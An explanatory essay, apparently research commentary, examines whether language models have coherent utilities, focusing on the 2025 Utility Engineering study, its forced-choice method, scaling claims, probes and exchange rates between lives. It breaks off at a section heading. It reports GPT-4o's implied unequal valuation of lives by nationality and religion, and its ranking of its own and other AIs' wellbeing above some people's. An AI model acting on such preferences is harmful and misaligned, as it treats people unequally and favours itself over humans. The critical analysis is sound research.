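# Do language models have coherent utilities? How far the evidence depends on the way the question is asked

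## What it means for a model's choices to be coherent

If someone asks a large language model which of two things it would prefer, it will usually name one. Economists and philosophers have long had tools for judging whether a person's answers to such questions fit together. The main one is the utility function, which gives every possible state of affairs a number, with higher numbers for the states the person prefers. In February 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and two universities applied these tools to language models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 outcomes, short texts such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and showed them to the models in pairs, thousands of times over, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". A utility function fitted the answers, and it fitted larger models' answers better. The group calculated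 from utilities of this kind that GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as worth one Japanese life.

Researchers disagree about whether such numbers describe the model or the questionnaire. If they describe the model, much the same numbers should turn up however the question is asked, and they should bear some relation to what the model does. If they describe the questionnaire, the pattern depends on using one wording with two permitted answers, and another wording would produce a different pattern. A good fit does not settle this. A respondent that always picked the option with the longer text would never contradict itself, and a utility function that counted letters would predict every choice, but it would reveal nothing about how the respondent values the outcomes described.

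### Rankings and cycles

A preference relation records how an agent compares each pair of outcomes x and y. The agent may strictly prefer x to y (written x ≻ y), strictly prefer y to x, or be indifferent, ranking them as equally good (x ~ y). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from two conditions on this relation. Completeness requires that one of these three comparisons hold for every pair. Transitivity requires that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. For a finite set of outcomes, a utility function that reproduces the whole ranking exists if and only if both conditions hold. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences that meet both conditions coherent. In practice, the degree of coherence depends on how well a single ranking or utility function accounts for all the choices.

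Choices among just three outcomes can be impossible to represent with a utility function. Suppose a model picks a kayak over a horse, a horse over a parrot, and a parrot over a kayak. A utility function would need U(kayak) > U(horse) > U(parrot) > U(kayak), which is impossible whatever utilities it gives to other outcomes. Such cycles can easily arise by chance. Three pairwise choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a respondent that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The share of cycles among randomly drawn triples is therefore a useful first measure of disorder.

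The usual argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each exchange she likes. Starting with A, she swaps it for C, C for B and B for A, and ends up with the same stamp and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that there is always some payment small enough to be worth making, which not everyone grants. The same entry shows how careful comparisons can also produce a cycle. It describes three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The first box has a better red ball than the second, the second has a better green ball than the third, the third has a better blue ball than the first, and all else is equal. A buyer who judges each pair by the one difference between the boxes will have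 cyclic preferences, with a good reason for each one.

Completeness is the more awkward condition for language models. It is doubtful even for people, since a reasonable person may have no view on how two more people learning to read ranks against two more people living to sixty. Having no view differs from indifference. If someone is indifferent between two outcomes, a small improvement to one should tip the choice, whereas someone with no view may still have none after the improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if "preference" just means choice, and the chooser has to choose, completeness holds automatically. A question that accepts only "A" or "B" therefore guarantees completeness whatever the model answers. To find out whether a model has a view, researchers need indirect signs, such as how firmly it keeps to an answer when the question varies.

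### From order to distance

Completeness and transitivity give only an ordinal utility function, whose numbers show only the order of the outcomes. The values 1, 2 and 1,000 represent a ranking of three outcomes as well as 1, 2 and 3 do. Averages of such numbers are meaningless, because comparisons between them can change while the order stays the same. If one pair of outcomes has ordinal utilities 2 and 4 and another has 0 and 5, the first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 preserves the order of all four outcomes but gives the second pair the higher average, 5 against 3.

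Cardinal utility adds distances to a ranking, so we can ask whether the step from x to y is bigger than the step from y to z. The standard way to measure these distances, due to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses gambles. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. The values of the end points are arbitrary, and with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4. As with temperatures in Celsius, we can compare differences, but it is meaningless to say that one option has twice the utility of another.

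This construction relies on the expected utility property, by which the utility of a gamble equals the average of the utilities of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. If receiving nothing has utility 0 and receiving $100 has utility 1, an even chance of either should have utility 0.5. An agent can rank every outcome without contradiction and still violate this property. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive the distances between utilities from choices among gambles, so the property is built into their scale. Mazeika and colleagues derived the distances from how inconsistent the model's answers were. They could therefore present a gamble to a model as one more outcome and compare its fitted utility with the weighted average. Because the two could have differed, the comparison has some value as a test.

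### Noisy answers

People and language models both give different answers to the same question on different occasions, though so far "the model picks the kayak" has meant that it always does. The software that runs a language model normally draws each answer at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns, so Mazeika and colleagues asked most of their questions ten times. If the model picks the kayak seven times out of ten, a strict preference relation can't represent this well. Worse, one stray answer can create a cycle in the recorded preferences even when the model's tendencies are orderly.

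A random utility model deals with this by letting the utility of each outcome vary around a mean. On each occasion, the chooser takes whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), a background paper from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences for that year's economics prize, distinguishes two readings of the variation. Psychologists treated choice itself as random, while McFadden treated each person's choice as determined and attributed the apparent randomness to what the analyst does not know. Both readings partly fit language models. The random draw used to sample an answer is real chance. But if an answer changes because the options have swapped places, the cause is systematic, and the change looks like noise only to a researcher who pools the two orders.

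The version in use here goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. It gives each outcome a normal distribution (a bell curve) of utilities, with mean μ and variance σ². If the draws for x and y are independent, the difference between them is also normal, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The chooser picks x whenever the difference is above zero, and so

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

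where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Say the kayak's mean is 1 higher than the horse's, and each variance is 0.5. The variances add up to 1, the square root of 1 is 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84: the kayak should win 84% of the time. With variances of 2 each, the same gap in means gives Φ(0.5), or about 69%. Equal means give 50% whatever the variances.

The formula can test coherence when outcomes form a chain. Suppose the horse's mean is also 1 above the parrot's, again with variances of 0.5. The kayak's mean is then 2 above the parrot's, so the utility model predicts, before that pair is tested, that the kayak will be chosen about 98% of the time. If the parrot is usually chosen instead, no set of means can fit all three results. Researchers therefore fit the means and variances on some of the choices and check them on the others. The share of those other choices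 that the utility model predicts correctly is its held-out accuracy. With 500 outcomes this is a demanding check, because fewer than 1,000 free numbers have to account for 124,750 possible pairs. It would be much less demanding with four outcomes, which give six pairs and six free numbers.

The fitted numbers have no absolute unit. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the data determine the distances between outcomes only relative to the noise. Two outcomes are far apart if the chooser nearly always picks the same one. Thurstone acknowledged this in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, calling the scale "at best an artificial construct".

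The other concerns the bell curve. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time will tell*, point out that nobody can infer preferences from noisy choices without assuming something about the distribution of the noise. Suppose, for example, that x seems better than y by 1 on 60% of occasions and worse by 4 on the other 40%. Then x is chosen more often, although on average it is worse by 1. A symmetrical bell curve excludes such cases by assumption. *Time will tell* uses response times to address the problem, but these have no obvious counterpart when a language model returns a single letter. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) applied a related method to two sets of choice data and concluded that a substantial proportion of the transitivity violations were genuine, whereas a Thurstonian model has to treat all of them as noise.

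### How the question is put

The elicitation format is how someone asks for a preference, including the wording, the answers allowed, the order and labels of the options, and whether the model may reason first. Mazeika and colleagues used a forced choice. They asked the model "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", gave it options A and B, and told it to reply with only the letter. This format fits Thurstone's law, which he designed for comparisons in which the judge may not answer "equal", and it produces data that are easy to count. But a one-letter reply doesn't show whether the model has a strong preference, leans slightly towards one option, is indifferent, or has no view at all.

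An order effect is a change in the chosen outcome caused by swapping the order of the options. In an example from Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o chose between a car and different sums of money. In both orders, it preferred the car to $1,000 and $10,000 to the car. At $3,000, however, it answered "A" both times, so its choice depended on which option came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has no other way to do so. The model might instead be defaulting to a letter without comparing the options, and these three comparisons are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

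The answers are also stated preferences, meaning what an agent says it prefers, as opposed to revealed preferences, which are those its actions show. The distinction is not entirely sharp, because answering is itself an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person's answer can be treated either as verbal behaviour or as a report on that person's own mind. For a language model, the practical difference is whether anything depends on the answer, and a model that picks the kayak does not receive one.

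People's preferences also depend on how a question is asked. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, told students that a disease would kill 600 people and offered two programmes against it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saved nobody, and 72% chose the first. Another group read the same programmes described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first, and only 22% chose it. In another problem, students made two choices between gambles side by side, and 73% chose a combination that was $10 worse than another available combination, whatever happened. When Tversky and Kahneman added the gambles together and showed the totals to a new group, all 86 respondents avoided the worse combination.

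Few would conclude from this that people have no preferences about death or money. Some psychologists hold that people construct many of their preferences when asked, but even then some answers hardly change. It would be odd to hold a language model to a stricter standard and treat any change with the wording as proof that it has no preferences. The more useful evidence is how much its answers change, which changes to the question have this effect, and which answers stay the same. Describing outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved at least changes what the reader attends to. Swapping A and B changes nothing about the outcomes themselves, so a reversal there is harder to reconcile with a preference between them.

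### Four separate claims

The statement that language models have coherent utilities runs together four claims, which can be true or false largely independently of one another.

1. *Consistency within one format.* When every question has the same form, the choices contain few cycles, and a utility model predicts the held-out ones. The respondent that picks the longer text would pass this test perfectly.
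2. *The same ranking across formats.* After a change in the wording, the permitted answers or the layout, the outcomes still fall in roughly the same order. The longer-text respondent fails as soon as someone rewrites the options.
3. *The same magnitudes across formats.* The distances hold as well, and with them the exchange rates, that is, how many units of one good the fitted utilities treat as equal to one unit of another. This asks for much more than a stable ranking. One Japanese life could rank above one American life in two formats while the rate between them was ten in the first and barely above one in the second.
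4. *A link to behaviour.* The utilities from the questionnaire predict what the model does when it gives advice, writes freely or carries out a task. A model could give the same answers in every format and still act in ways that bear no relation to them.

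## The 2025 study that reported coherent utilities

Mazeika and colleagues tested five proprietary models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2) and 18 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. An appendix lists ten more open-weight models, so the set evidently varied between experiments. All of the models date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since released newer ones. The claim that drew attention was that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable. If that is true, the newest models should be the most coherent.

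### Collecting the answers

The 500 outcomes cover windfalls, chores, politics and catastrophes. In one the model receives $10, in another it becomes a fry cook at McDonald's, and in a third an asteroid devastates the Earth. Each prompt opens with the sentence "The following two options describe observations about the state of the world" and then presents the forced choice.

The prompt presents two possible pieces of news, which it calls "observations", and asks the model which implies the better world, not which outcome to bring about. It doesn't describe the current state of the world. In the later version of the paper, the group acknowledges that this makes models harder to compare. For example, a model that assumes cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to news of a cure.

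The group asked the model about each selected pair twenty times, ten times in each order, at temperature 1, the sampling setting that leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Order averaging then combines the twenty answers into one share. If the kayak wins 16 times against the horse, the recorded preference for the kayak is 80%. If the model answers "A" all twenty times, each outcome wins ten times and the result is recorded as an even split, just as it would be if the model had chosen at random and happened to pick each outcome ten times.

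Asking about all 124,750 pairs would take about 2.5 million answers per model. The group used 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total, and chose most of them based on earlier answers. It started with a random set in which every outcome appeared twice and fitted the Thurstonian utility model to the answers. It then picked about 500 untested pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted means and few comparisons so far, asked about those, and fitted the model again. Once the asteroid clearly ranks at the bottom, for example, comparing it with every minor gift adds little. By the end, each outcome had been in about 36 comparisons on average.

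The group tested the fitted utilities on other pairs, drawn at random, and counted a prediction as correct if it matched the outcome that the language model had chosen more often. This score is lenient because it ignores the strength of a preference, so a predicted 51% counts as correct when the observed share is 99%. Random pairs also include many in which the model clearly prefers one outcome, whereas the fitting concentrated on close calls. Accuracy could therefore be 90% across the held-out pairs but much lower for outcomes of similar utility. Those close comparisons matter most for an exchange rate, which depends on the quantities at which two goods have equal utility.

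### Coherence and capability

The group measured "scale" by each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects. Models with higher scores tended to do better on three measures of coherence. For comparison, the conference version adds a simulated respondent that answers "A" or "B" at random.

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU score | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
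| Average confidence (share of answers going to the favoured outcome) | 0.87 | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Preference cycles among random triples (correlation uses the logarithm) | −0.79 | about 2.5% | about 33% |
| Held-out accuracy of the utility model | 0.76 | 92.0% | 50.3% |

Random answers score 58.7% on confidence because twenty coin tosses rarely split evenly, and the larger side averages nearly twelve. Mazeika and colleagues treat rising confidence as a sign of completeness, but a forced choice guarantees completeness in the formal sense, so confidence is better read as a measure of how firmly the model prefers one option. It also gives some information about order effects. A pair on which the model always answers "A", whichever option is listed first, scores only 50%, so GPT-4o's average of 90.3% means it can have done this on at most about a fifth of the pairs.

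The paper puts the probability of a cycle below 1% for the largest models. But its figure for GPT-4o, which has the highest MMLU score of the 21 models charted, is about 2.5% (−1.61 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). Cycles are rare on either figure, and they are also rare in some later models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores from 0.957 for Qwen 3 8B to 1.000 for OpenAI's frontier models when they choose between financial portfolios. Portfolios are easier to rank consistently than 500 unrelated outcomes, because the analysis describes each one by its return and its risk.

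The scaling trend is harder to interpret than the scores. MMLU, like the preference questions, requires the model to pick a letter. A model that is poor at matching letters to options will lose marks on MMLU and also answer the preference questions erratically, whatever it prefers. Some of the correlation may come from this shared format, and later experiments that improve one option step by step give separate reasons to doubt the trend. A high score is also weak evidence of what drives the choices, since the respondent that always picks the longer text would score higher than GPT-4o on every row of the table.

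### Gambles, causes and delays

The lottery test is more informative, because a respondent that counts letters would fail it. The description of a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, is longer than the description of either prize, so that respondent would rate the gamble above both. Mazeika and colleagues found that the gap between a gamble's fitted utility and the probability-weighted average utility of its results shrank as models' MMLU scores rose (a correlation of −0.87). The correlation was weaker (−0.68) when the model had to infer the probabilities. In one example, they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 with the average over individual candidates.

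These results are good evidence that the content of the options affects the answers, and that the distances between utilities are meaningful within this format. They are weaker evidence that models maximise expected utility, because the gap is smaller but still present, and a model could be applying what it learned from textbooks about how to value a gamble.

In another experiment, the group looked for outcomes that models value because of what they lead to. It wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion, with a 70% chance of getting it, or does not, with a 20% chance. If promotion is worth 1 and burning out is worth 0, the starting states should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. More capable models' utilities came closer to this kind of pattern. When the group used unrealistic probabilities, with hard work making promotion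 less likely, the fit was poor for models of all abilities. Models that valued hard work for its results would produce this pattern, but so would models that had simply absorbed the good reputation of hard work from human writing.

In a test with delayed money, however, the more capable models resembled people more than they resembled the ideal agent of decision theory. The models chose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 paid one to sixty months later. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly, and the curve fitted more capable models better than less capable ones. People often discount this way too, and it can make them reverse their choices as time passes. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later take the $100 at once. An agent with a constant discount rate would not do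 this.

### Models that agree with one another

Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utilities of different models by calculating the cosine similarity between their lists of fitted means. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists are proportional and about 0 when they are unrelated. More capable models had more similar lists. As MMLU scores rose, the spread between a model's utilities and those of the four models with the closest scores fell almost linearly (a correlation of −0.98). Mazeika and colleagues call this utility convergence and suggest that overlapping training text is the main cause.

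Convergence makes it unlikely that each capable model has an arbitrary ranking of its own. But it doesn't show that values change as models grow, because less noisy measurement would also make the fitted lists of utilities more alike. Suppose every model had identical underlying utilities, and each fitted list added independent errors. Any two lists would correlate at about 0.5 if the errors had the same variance as the utilities, and at about 0.91 if the errors had a tenth of that variance. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the whole procedure on each model and correcting the correlations between models for how well each model agrees with itself.

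### Reading utilities from the activations

A utility function can summarise a set of answers without corresponding to anything inside the model. The group used linear probes to look for something that does correspond. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the weights chosen to predict some quantity. The model read one outcome at a time, and the probe predicted that outcome's mean and variance. The group fitted the weights to the model's "A" and "B" answers and tested them on held-out choices. For Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of three Llama models tested, the probe did little better than chance. As model size increased, the probe's accuracy approached that of the directly fitted utilities.

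So in larger models, the information needed to predict a choice is already present when the model reads an outcome by itself. That counts against the idea that the ranking comes entirely from the way the model handles the letters. But the probes do not settle whether the ranking depends on the format, because the group trained them on the same forced-choice answers, and a probe picks up whatever property predicts those answers. For the respondent that prefers longer texts, a probe would pick up text length and predict held-out choices very well. A test across formats would train the probe on forced choices and check whether it predicts answers to a question asked another way.

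The improvement with size is also ambiguous, because larger models represent most things better and give a probe more numbers to combine. The trend would be evidence about values in particular only if probe accuracy rose faster with size for utilities than for other properties.

A model also may not use a quantity that can be read from its activations. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in two newer models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The models chose which of two tasks to carry out, and probes then predicted the utilities of unseen tasks, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.94. Both did better than probes on a separate text-encoding model, which the researchers used to check how far a task's content alone explains the result. In Gemma, the researchers also added the probe's direction to the activations for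 one task and subtracted it for the other. As they varied the strength of this change from strongly negative to strongly positive, the share of choices going to the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction had no effect.

That is much stronger evidence than a correlation, at least for Gemma. The same methods produced no comparable effect in Qwen. The direction also separates true statements from false ones in both models, so it may represent something broader than a preference between tasks. The training data were again choices between two options, although here the model then did the task it picked.

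### From a good fit to a value system

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models. This conclusion first requires that the letter a model returns reflect a comparison of the two outcomes. There is good evidence of this in the more capable models, which rate gambles sensibly and mostly choose the same outcome when the options are swapped.

A single utility function, with some noise, must then account for the comparisons. GPT-4o's 92.0%, against 50.3% for random answers, clearly supports this. But *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) disputes that the remaining inconsistency is just noise. It tests a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If x beats y at least half the time, and y beats z at least half the time, then x should beat z at least as often as x beats y or y beats z, whichever is more frequent.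 The condition holds whenever the utilities of all outcomes vary in the same way around their means. The paper found statistically significant violations in every combination of model and dataset it examined, and proposes instead that several rankings predict the choices better than one.

This is a problem for utility models with equal noise, but less clearly for the one fitted in 2025, which gives each outcome its own variance. If the kayak, the horse and the parrot have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.01, 0.01 and 4, then by Thurstone's formula the kayak beats the horse almost always, the horse beats the parrot 69% of the time, and the kayak beats the parrot only 84% of the time. These probabilities break the condition even though they all come from a single utility model. A test would have to allow for unequal variances to rule out this version.

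The 2025 study's evidence is weakest for the next step in its argument, that the fitted function is a property of the model and not of the questionnaire. The researchers repeated their procedure with other wordings, labels and languages, but always allowed only two answers. To support the further claim that models use their utilities when they act, they had models answer hypothetical questions in their own words.

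The remaining question is partly one of definition. The conference version describes utilities as a coordinate system for whatever values an agent holds. If having a value system means only that an agent's choices fit such coordinates, a good fit nearly establishes that the agent has one, but then the respondent that counts letters has one too. The paper's opening illustration makes the much stronger claim that utility maximisation shapes what AIs produce and that AIs are acquiring goals of their own. It contrasts this with the view that their preferences are "random and meaningless". Random answers are easy to rule out, but answers can be non-random for many reasons that don't involve goals.

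The Center for AI Safety presented the result in AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval* as a challenge to the view that AI outputs merely reflect biases in the training data. Yet the group attributes utility convergence to models learning from much the same text. The paper answers that utilities have far more structure than simple biases and make goal-directed behaviour possible. The distinction is fair, but it depends on a link between utilities and behaviour, which a good fit does not establish.

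The same gap affects the group's proposed remedy, utility control. The researchers simulated an assembly of US citizens, six per question, by giving Llama 3.3 70B profiles drawn from census data. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the assembly's choices. On test questions, the smaller model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The test questions also asked for one of two letters, so the result shows that training can change a model's answers in that format. It would be a change in the model's values only if the answers reflected those values.

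### What changed in the conference version

The paper appeared later in 2025 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Its abstract still states that value systems have emerged "in a meaningful sense". The evidence is easier to check in this version, which adds the random respondent, the number of pairs and parameters, and a statement that the held-out pairs were random. In a new appendix on limitations, Mazeika and colleagues discuss the missing baseline. They also concede that utilities are awkward for absolute moral rules, which would need infinite values, and are therefore "necessary but not sufficient" for a complete account of value.

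The conference version also shifts the emphasis slightly. It drops "genuine" from the phrase "the emergence of genuine internal utilities" in the preprint's conclusion. It also moves the exchange rates and the free-form answers from the main text to appendices, which leaves the coherence results at the centre. It uses the same models and the same forced choice. None of the additions tests whether models still show coherent utilities when they may decline to choose.

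### Whose preferences?

Some readers of the preprint accepted most of the data but proposed a different explanation for the trend. Developers train chat models to play a helpful assistant, a character with fairly predictable opinions about asteroids and global poverty. These readers suggested that models of all sizes represent that character's preferences, but small models express them less consistently when they have to answer with one letter. If so, greater scale would make the preferences easier to measure without creating them.

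More sampling could test whether small models hold the same preferences as large ones but answer with more noise. If they do, a much larger sample should bring their rankings closer to those of large models. Suppose a small model chooses the kayak over the horse 55% of the time, whatever the order. In a sample of twenty answers, the kayak would be ahead only 59% of the time, with a tie 16% of the time and the horse ahead 25% of the time. With a thousand answers, the kayak would be ahead almost every time. Mazeika and colleagues report that taking more than twenty answers made little difference in preliminary experiments, but they do not say in which models. Extra samples would not help if a model has a fixed habit of answering "A".

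One of the group's own checks supports the idea that utilities belong to the character a model is playing. The utilities changed when the prompt told a model to answer as a particular politician. Those for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. The same trained parameters can evidently produce different rankings, so a utility function fitted without such an instruction describes the model's default character.

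Gilg and colleagues found a similar dependence inside Gemma. Their probe scored harmless tasks 4.52 points above harmful ones under the default assistant, but 1.15 points below them under a prompt for an evil persona. The scores from a probe on the separate text encoder did not reverse, which suggests that the change reflects the persona's evaluation and not just the words of the prompt. The evil persona's utilities correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15), yet the probe trained on the assistant still partly predicted them (0.24). The personas seem to share some of the process that ranks tasks, even though their rankings differ. The researchers found no clear sign of a common set of underlying preferences.

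This supports the reading that the utilities describe the preferences of the character the model is playing. Those preferences still matter, because the default assistant is the character most users meet. The result doesn't explain the trend with scale, because testing two models from different families can't establish whether a small model has the same preferences as a large one or hardly any.

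## Exchange rates between lives, and their repeat on newer models

The best-known figure in *Utility Engineering* is GPT-4o's exchange rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to one-letter answers, fitted curves to those utilities, and calculated where two curves reach the same utility, rather than asking GPT-4o how many Americans it would give up.

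### From letters to lives

Each outcome in this experiment reports that a certain number of people from one group have been saved from terminal illness. Ten people from Japan, a hundred people from Japan and a hundred people from the United States are three separate outcomes. The model compares them two at a time, in the usual forced choice, and the Thurstonian utility model gives each a mean utility. For each group X, the researchers then draw a curve through the utilities for different numbers of people N:

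U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Because ln(1) is 0, b is the utility of saving one member of the group. The slope a shows how quickly utility rises with the number of people. Every tenfold increase in that number adds about 2.3a to the utility, whether from 1 to 10 or from 100 to 1,000.

Two quantities are equivalent when their utilities are equal, so that a_X ln(N_X) + b_X = a_Y ln(N_Y) + b_Y. If both groups have the same slope, this rearranges to

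N_X / N_Y = exp( (b_Y − b_X) / a )

Suppose the slope is 0.5, saving one American has utility 0, and saving one Japanese person has utility 1.15. Dividing the gap between the curves, 1.15, by the slope gives 2.3, and exp(2.3) is about 10, so saving ten Americans has about the same utility as saving one Japanese person. Replacing "the United States" with "Japan" in the text therefore raises the fitted utility about as much as multiplying the number of people by ten.

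So the rate compares the model's reaction to the group with its reaction to the number, and it can be large because the first is strong or because the second is weak. If a model picks the Japanese option 69% of the time when the numbers are equal, and the variances are 0.5, the gap in utility is 0.5. With a slope of 1, the rate is exp(0.5), or about 1.6. With a slope of 0.2, meaning that the number of people has little effect on the model's choices, the rate is exp(2.5), or about 12. The preference between the groups is equally mild in both cases, and readers can't tell which case applies unless the slope is reported with the rate.

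When the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on how many lives are compared. If the American curve has a slope of 1, the Japanese curve has a slope of 1.2, and the Japanese curve is higher by 1 at one person, then one Japanese life equals 2.7 American lives, but a hundred Japanese lives equal about 683 American lives, or 6.8 each. Starting from one American life instead gives a rate of 2.3 American lives per Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to make the rates reciprocal, so that they can express every group relative to one reference group, such as Japan.

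Because the utility is logarithmic, each additional life adds less than the one before, so the phrase "the value of a life" is also misleading. If the model's choices had the expected utility property, it would be indifferent between saving ten people for certain and a gamble with equal chances of saving one person or a hundred. A planner who weighted every life equally would take the gamble, because it saves 50.5 people on average.

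### The published rates

GPT-4o's exchange rates put lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. The full order, from most to least valued, was Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Arctotherium (2025), a pseudonymous blogger who later repeated the experiment, puts the ratio between Nigeria and the United States at roughly 20 to 1. The ratio between Nigeria and Japan is only about 2 to 1, so most of the spread lies between Japan and the United States.

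It is not entirely clear which wording produced the country chart. Arctotherium attributes it to a measure called "deaths" in the released code, while another reader who ran the code got a very similar chart from the terminal-illness questions.

For religion, GPT-4o's answers implied an exchange rate of about ten Christian lives to one atheist life. A third set of questions concerned wellbeing, measured in quality-adjusted life years (one is equal to a year of life in full health). Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain people, which they call selfish.

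Whether GPT-4o's preference is selfish depends on how the model interprets "you". In a smaller rerun on GPT-4o mini, life years were worth much more when they went to "you" than when they went to "You (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)". They were worth even less when the text dropped "you" and mentioned only the AI assistant. If the model interpreted "you" as itself, all three values should have been about equal. It may instead have interpreted "you" as a person, which is what the word usually refers to in human writing. GPT-4o could differ from GPT-4o mini, but the same check would be needed before calling its preference selfish.

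Mazeika and colleagues add that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people if someone asks it outright. They regard the rates as implicit in its preferences and visible only through many comparisons. This reasoning is plausible for people, who often hide prejudices that their choices reveal. But GPT-4o's denial and its answers in the comparisons are both responses to questions, so trusting the comparisons over the denial needs a separate argument. The answers in the comparisons might be less guarded, or they might be what a model produces when it has to rank groups that it would otherwise decline to rank.

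### What would count as trading lives

One reader of the preprint objected that no model had been observed trading lives. Someone who hears that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life will probably expect one of three behaviors. The model might recommend sacrificing nine Americans to save one Japanese person when asked for advice on a military conflict. It might multiply the benefit of each Japanese life saved by ten when comparing charities. Or it might accept ten times as many expected deaths when running a company with dangerous work if the employees were American rather than Japanese. Researchers could test for all three by simulating the situation and changing only the nationalities. The published rate doesn't come from such tests, and the reader considered it very weak evidence that the model would behave in any of these ways.

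The group replied that the logarithmic curves fit the utilities very well, and that it had left out the cases where they did not. This answers a worry about the calculation, since reducing a set of utilities to one rate loses little information if the curves fit closely. It doesn't address the objection's main point, which was about inferring what a model would advise or do from its answers.

The group's better reply was that values about hypothetical cases are worth studying in themselves. If a man says he hates the people of some country, others have reason to worry before he harms anyone. That seems right, and a developer would surely want to know if its model's answers follow such a pattern. But the man chose what to say, while GPT-4o was made to pick one of two groups thousands of times. Its preferences between groups also became much weaker when each option stated who would die.

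### Errors in the estimates

Even as summaries of the answers, the rates have a margin of error that might not show in a ranking. The group asked about only a sample of the possible pairs of outcomes, roughly 2n log₂(n) pairs for n outcomes, a number inspired by methods for sorting a list when some comparisons are wrong. With 100 outcomes, that would be about 1,330 of the 4,950 possible pairs. In the group's preliminary experiments, utilities from such samples had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.97 with utilities from all pairs.

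Those correlations are high for a ranking, but an exchange rate depends exponentially on differences in utility. At a correlation of 0.95, the typical discrepancy for one outcome is about 0.31 standard deviations of the utilities. If a tenfold increase in the number of people changes utility by one standard deviation, an error of that size in the height of a curve would change the rate by a factor of 10^0.31, or about 2. Fitting a curve through several quantities averages out part of this error, but not any part that shifts all of a group's outcomes in the same direction.

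A rerun of the released code also produced obvious mistakes. The experiments included sums of money to measure the value of other outcomes, and the fitted utilities sometimes put $600,000 above $800,000. Models chose the larger sum when asked directly. The mistake can arise when a model is never asked about that pair, so the order has to be inferred from comparisons with other outcomes. If $800,000 happened to be compared with more strongly preferred outcomes, its fitted utility may be too low. This error also affects the fitted utilities of the outcomes it was compared with.

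The reader who noticed this suggested building the logarithmic curve into the utility model, or at least requiring that more of a good never have lower utility. The group preferred to fit each outcome freely, because only then could it discover whether the utilities followed such a curve. It also reported that the sums of money often fell into the right order when it asked about every pair. Free fitting is better for testing the shape of the curve, but once researchers accept the shape and want an accurate rate, a constrained fit would make better use of the same answers.

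Mazeika and colleagues removed any group or individual whose utilities missed the fitted curve by a mean squared error of more than 0.05, a typical miss of about 0.22 on a scale that runs roughly from −3 to 3. The remaining fits are therefore good partly because the poor ones were removed. The threshold also lets through cases where the number of people saved barely affects utility. If saving 10 people and saving 1,000 people have nearly the same utility, a flat line fits almost perfectly and passes the test, but dividing by its near-zero slope makes the exchange rate enormous. Checking the size of the slope, or how much of the variation the curve explains, would catch this.

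Even so, the American and Japanese rates were probably not equal, because an error of a factor of two would still leave a ratio of ten at five or twenty. But this uncertainty means that the order of two neighbouring groups, or the difference between a rate of 10 and one of 15, deserves little weight.

### The October 2025 repeat

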